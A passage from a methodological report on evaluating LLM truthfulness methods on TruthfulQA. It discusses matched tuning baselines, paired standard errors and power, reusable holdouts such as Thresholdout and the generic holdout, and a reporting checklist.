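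### Baselines with the same search budget

Greedy decoding has nothing to tune, so comparing it with the best of 60 settings of a new method favours the new method. Choosing the best setting on development data prevents a lucky choice from inflating the test score, but tuning also brings real improvements that an untuned baseline lacks. A team that scores 60 settings of its method should therefore score about 60 settings of each serious baseline.

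One baseline is ordinary sampling at different temperatures and top-p values, where top-p restricts sampling to the most probable tokens. On Sun's first 100 questions, a top-p of 0.5 did as well as a temperature of 0.3, and both scored slightly higher than the trained adapter, although the differences were within the noise.

Prompting is a harder baseline to beat. Wording affects scores enough to justify a proper search for a good prompt. On the same 200 questions, one of Sun's self-critique prompts scored 65.5% and another 73.5%. Telling the model to rewrite its answer without any critique also scored 73.5%, so a baseline can show that part of a method is unnecessary. Evaluators should also compare a method fitted on labelled TruthfulQA examples with a prompt that contains examples from the same data. Such a prompt beat ITI in Li and colleagues' own comparison.

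For steering methods, the team should include a random direction as a control, and preferably several, because a single one may do unusually well or badly by chance. Each should get the same search over layers and strengths as the real direction. Directions fitted to shuffled labels are a stricter control. If the real direction beats these controls by much less than it beats greedy decoding, most of the apparent gain comes from disturbing the model and picking a good setting.

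All the systems should also have the same limit on answer length, unlike the first and revised answers in Sun's self-critique test.

### How large a gain 817 questions can detect

Both systems answer the same questions, so the analysis should use the difference between their marks on each question. Questions that both get right or both get wrong do not help to decide which system is better. Let d be the share of questions on which the marks differ, g the gain and n the number of questions. For marks of 0 or 1, the standard error of the gain is

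SE = √( (d − g²) / n ).

In Sun's comparison on all 817 questions, the adapter TRACE-LD passed 72 questions that greedy decoding failed and failed 88 that greedy decoding passed. The two methods' results differed on 160 questions (19.6%), and the gain was −2.0 pp. The formula gives a standard error of 1.55 pp and a 95% interval from −5.0 to +1.1 pp. Sun's interval, calculated by resampling the questions, runs from −4.9 to +1.1 pp.

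If a team treated the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, the standard error would be 2.4 pp, and the team would need almost two and a half times as many questions to recover the lost precision. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general because it adds precision without new data.

A test should also have enough power, which is the probability of detecting a gain that really exists. Miller gives the number of questions needed to detect a true gain of δ. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, it is

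n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance, from question to question, of the difference between the two systems' expected marks. The σ² terms measure how much each system's mark varies when it answers the same question again, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so the σ² terms are zero if the judge is also consistent. What remains is ω² = d − δ². With d at 19.6%, detecting 2 pp takes

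n = 7.85 × (0.196 − 0.0004) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,800 questions.

The table shows the smallest true gain that a test can detect with 80% power:

| Test questions | Marks differ on 10% | Marks differ on 19.6% | Marks differ on 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 409 | 4.3 pp | 6.1 pp | 8.7 pp |
| 817 | 3.1 pp | 4.3 pp | 6.2 pp |
| 3,800 | 1.4 pp | 2.0 pp | 2.9 pp |

The headline gains of ITI and DoLa are well above these limits, but rival methods often differ by only 1 to 3 pp, which is not, especially when a paper tests on only half the questions. Miller suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a difference of 3 pp. The example assumes continuous scores and a variance of 1/9. For right-or-wrong marks that differ as often as Sun's did, detecting 3 pp would take about 1,700 questions.

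Many people run models with random sampling rather than greedy decoding, and a test meant to reflect their use should also sample randomly. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test. Averaging several answers to each question is better. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The improvement levels off after that, because more answers can't make up for a small number of questions.

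These calculations treat the questions as independent. When questions come in related groups, the true standard error can be much larger. Miller found that it was three times the simple estimate on one reading benchmark. If the gains on questions within each TruthfulQA category had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error would rise by about 40%, from 1.55 to 2.2 pp. (The variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × 0.05, with m ≈ 21 questions per category.) Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for an honesty method, but any team with a score for each question could.

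*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the standard error is half the proper size, a useless method would appear significantly different from the baseline about a third of the time, instead of 5%. The same paper reports a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. A team evaluating an honesty method could do the same with two sampled runs of its baseline. If these appear to differ significantly more often than expected by chance, the scoring or the error bars are wrong.

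A team also has to account for the number of comparisons it reports. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can apply Holm's correction to all the comparisons in an analysis. With four comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/4, or 0.0125, to count as significant, and the next smallest below 0.05/3, or 0.017. Sun compared four methods with greedy decoding on all 817 questions under the original judge. The fact-checker prompt's large gain would easily remain significant after the correction, but self-critique, which had the second-smallest p-value at 0.022, would not.

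Failing to find a gain does not prove there is none. To conclude that a method makes no important difference, a team should decide beforehand what counts as unimportant, perhaps 3 pp in either direction, and check that the whole 90% interval lies within those bounds. TRACE-LD's interval would run from about −4.5 to +0.6 pp, so even 817 questions are too few to rule out appreciable harm from the adapter.

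### Sharing a test set between many attempts

The safest test is a locked set of questions that the team uses once. Before opening it, the team records the code, settings, prompts, judge and main metric. This resembles preregistration, in which scientists commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before collecting data. The team can explore as much as it likes on development data, but if the method fails the locked test, the team needs new questions for the next version.

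*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme for repeated attempts that freezes each candidate before collecting a fresh sample to test it. Every attempt gets an unbiased estimate, but 20 attempts with 817 questions each would require 16,340 questions. Writing that many good questions about misconceptions would be a large project.

Thresholdout is supposed to avoid this expense. An organiser keeps the holdout secret, while the developers can see the development data. Dwork and colleagues define the procedure as follows:

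1. The developers submit a version of their method, and the organiser computes its score on both sets.
2. The organiser compares the two scores. If they differ by less than a threshold, to which the organiser adds a little random noise, the developers get back only the development score.
3. If they differ by more, the developers get the holdout score with random noise added, and the organiser deducts one from a fixed budget.
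4. When the budget runs out, the holdout is closed.

Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points. If a version scores 62% on the development data and 60% on the holdout, its developers receive the answer 62% and learn only that the holdout score is not far from this. If a version scores 70% on the development data and 60% on the holdout, it has probably overfitted the development data, and its developers might receive the answer 60.8%.

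In a simulation with 10,000 holdout items and purely random labels, reusing an ordinary holdout produced a classifier that appeared to be over 63% accurate, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevented this false result. However, Dwork and colleagues used less noise and a lower threshold in the simulation than their proof requires, so the proof does not guarantee Thresholdout's success there.

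For a small budget B, their guarantee for m versions requires a holdout of

n ≥ 1,536 × B × ln(4m/β) / τ²,

where τ is the largest error allowed and β the probability of exceeding it. For ten versions, a budget of one and β = 5%, the numerator is about 10,270. With 817 questions, τ comes out at 3.5, or 350 percentage points, which is meaningless for a score between 0 and 100%. Limiting the error to 5 pp would take about 4.1 million questions. *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* (2019) gets a similar figure, 3.7 million, for slightly weaker confidence.

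Thresholdout would not work well on TruthfulQA even if a team did without its guarantee, which rests on a pessimistic worst-case proof. If the team split the questions in half and compared the method's gain on the two halves, the difference between the gains would have a standard error of about 3.1 pp. That difference would exceed a threshold of 4 pp by chance about one time in five. Raising the threshold to 6 pp would fix that, but tuning usually inflates scores by only 1 or 2 pp, so the organiser would seldom notice the inflation.

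Better algorithms exist, but they also need more data. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) found that the known guarantees often did worse than splitting the data into fresh pieces. The paper's method, Guess and Check, uses a holdout to check an analyst's proposed estimate and error margin. In the experiments, it beat splitting when there were about 2,000 or more data points.

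The "generic holdout" is more practical for a small test. In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) propose that the organiser tell developers only whether each version passed. If developers may submit up to s versions and must stop after k have passed, the chance of approving any useless version is at most s^k × p, where p is the chance that a single useless version passes. For k = 1, this is the ordinary union bound. It holds even though developers can redesign their method after every failure, because the answers before the first pass can only be a run of failures.

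Suppose an organiser allows 20 attempts and wants at most a 2.5% chance of approving a useless method. Each version must then pass at p = 0.00125, which means beating the baseline by 3.02 standard errors. On 817 questions with a standard error of 1.55 pp, that is an observed gain of 4.7 pp. The options compare as follows:

| Procedure | What developers learn | Questions for up to 20 attempts | True gain detected with 80% power |
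|---|---|---|---|
| Locked test | the gain, once | 817, for one attempt only | 4.3 pp |
| Fresh questions each time | the gain, every time | 16,340 | 6.0 pp |
| Generic holdout, first pass ends it | pass or fail | 817 | 6.0 pp |
| Thresholdout | the development score, or a noisy holdout score | millions, for a useful guarantee | no useful guarantee at 817 |

Fresh questions require the same correction for 20 attempts, so developers can't detect a smaller gain per attempt with them than with the generic holdout. The advantage of fresh questions is that developers learn the size of each gain. Allowing 100 attempts on the generic holdout raises the smallest detectable gain to only 6.7 pp, while allowing two successes in 20 attempts raises it to about 7.3 pp.

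A version that passes has probably been a little lucky, so its measured gain on the generic holdout will tend to be too high. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping a second holdout to measure the gain of the version that passes. They also propose that journals could hold the data and run the tests, which would keep developers from seeing the answers.

A leaderboard for honesty methods would need a secret set of questions, which someone would have to write because TruthfulQA is public. An ordinary leaderboard can send its questions to a model over the internet, or give them to developers and collect the answers. But giving developers the questions would reveal them, and steering needs access to the model's activations, which most commercial services do not offer. The leaderboard's organiser would therefore have to run the developers' code on a copy of an open-weight model.

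Running the code centrally takes graphics processors, staff time and some care about security. The code should run without internet access, and the developers should get back only the permitted result, because a program could otherwise copy the questions into its output. The organiser can also compute the multiple-choice scores and check that a method's token probabilities add up to 1, which would have caught the missing softmax in DoLa's evaluation. Nobody outside the developing company could run such a test on a closed model.

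### Checks after the main test

The team should freeze the method and test it on a second benchmark with the same directions, layers, strength and prompt. If they retune the strength, as Wang and colleagues did for TruthFlow, the result no longer describes the version that passed the first test. The second benchmark should use a different format and include free-form answers, which were missing from ITI's frozen tests because the model chose between answers it was given. The team should also measure general ability and count refusals, because a method can improve truthfulness by making the model less useful.

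Sun's adapter shows why testing on a second benchmark is useful. Its loss of 2.0 pp on TruthfulQA could have been chance, but it lost 5.8 pp (interval 2.4 to 9.2) on 500 HaluEval questions, even though its training examples came from HaluEval. It also lost 1.4 pp on TriviaQA. Chain-of-thought prompting gained 12 pp on 200 TruthfulQA questions and 5.6 pp on TriviaQA, so its gain is less likely to be specific to questions about misconceptions.

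The team should store all answers so that other judges can mark them later. A judge that makes mistakes at the same rate for both systems does limited harm. If it wrongly marks 10% of true answers and 10% of untrue ones, a true gain of 5 percentage points will appear as 4. A judge that treats the two systems differently, for example because one writes longer answers, is more dangerous, and this is how self-critique's gain could reverse under another judge. People could settle many such cases with little work by marking the answers on which the judges disagree, without knowing which system wrote them. They should also mark a random sample of the other answers, in case all the judges share a mistake.

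To check for style cues, the team can compare the method's gain on TruthfulQA-476 with its gain on the 314 pairs that Namjoo and colleagues removed. A method that has learned to favour negative answers should gain more on the removed pairs. This check will catch only strong effects. If marks with and without the method differ on a fifth of the questions, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of 3.2 pp, so the test has 80% power only for differences of about 9 pp or more. Adding questions whose true answer is "yes" would also help, because a bias towards "no" should lower the score on them.

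### Sun's seven-point checklist

The checklist in Sun's study asks researchers to do the following:

1. Report any overlap between training and test data, with dataset versions and the identifiers of the examples.
2. Use judges from several model families, and report the effect under each judge separately for truthfulness and informativeness, along with how far the judges agree.
3. Try at least two wordings of the judge's instructions on the same answers.
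4. Compare the method with a range of temperature and top-p settings, using the same questions and the same limit on answer length.
5. Report separate results by length, refusals and remarks about the answer itself, and give the exact rules for sorting answers into these groups.
6. Give paired confidence intervals from at least 1,000 resamples, with random seeds and the statistical tests used.
7. Repeat the evaluation, with at least three seeds where that makes sense, and explain what varied and how the program handled failures.

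These points address most of the scoring problems found in honesty research, but not adaptive reuse. The checklist does not cover how many versions the researchers scored, which questions they used to choose between them, or whether earlier TruthfulQA results influenced the design. A team could try 50 settings on all 817 questions, report the best one and still satisfy every point.

The confidence intervals in point 6 would not reveal this. If a team tested 50 useless settings whose measured differences from greedy decoding were independent, at least one would appear significantly better 72% of the time. The figure would be lower if the settings were similar, but the interval around the best one would still not account for how the team found it. The team could supply most of the missing information by logging every configuration it scored and stating which questions it used for fitting, for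 selection and for the final test.

### Whether tuning everything on the test set is good enough

A team might object that all this is unnecessary if everyone tunes on the test set in the same way. Fregonara and colleagues found that rankings hardly changed when they tuned eight models this way. They suggest that researchers who tune on test data should disclose it, which would make comparisons between such results more useful.

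That is a reasonable way to compare published methods when no clean test exists, but it works only if the methods have had similar amounts of tuning. TruthFlow, for example, has far more settings to tune than DoLa. Fregonara and colleagues found that even with equal search budgets, average inflation on RTE ranged from 1.3 pp for one model to 2.8 pp for another. Such differences can change the ranking of methods whose true scores are within about 1.5 pp of each other.

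A ranking also doesn't show how much an honesty method improves on the plain model, which matters to someone deciding whether to use one at all. Tuning on the test set inflates that gain, because the plain model gets no benefit from it. If every method makes the model give the negative answers that TruthfulQA rewards, the ranking may be stable even though none of the methods helps with other questions.
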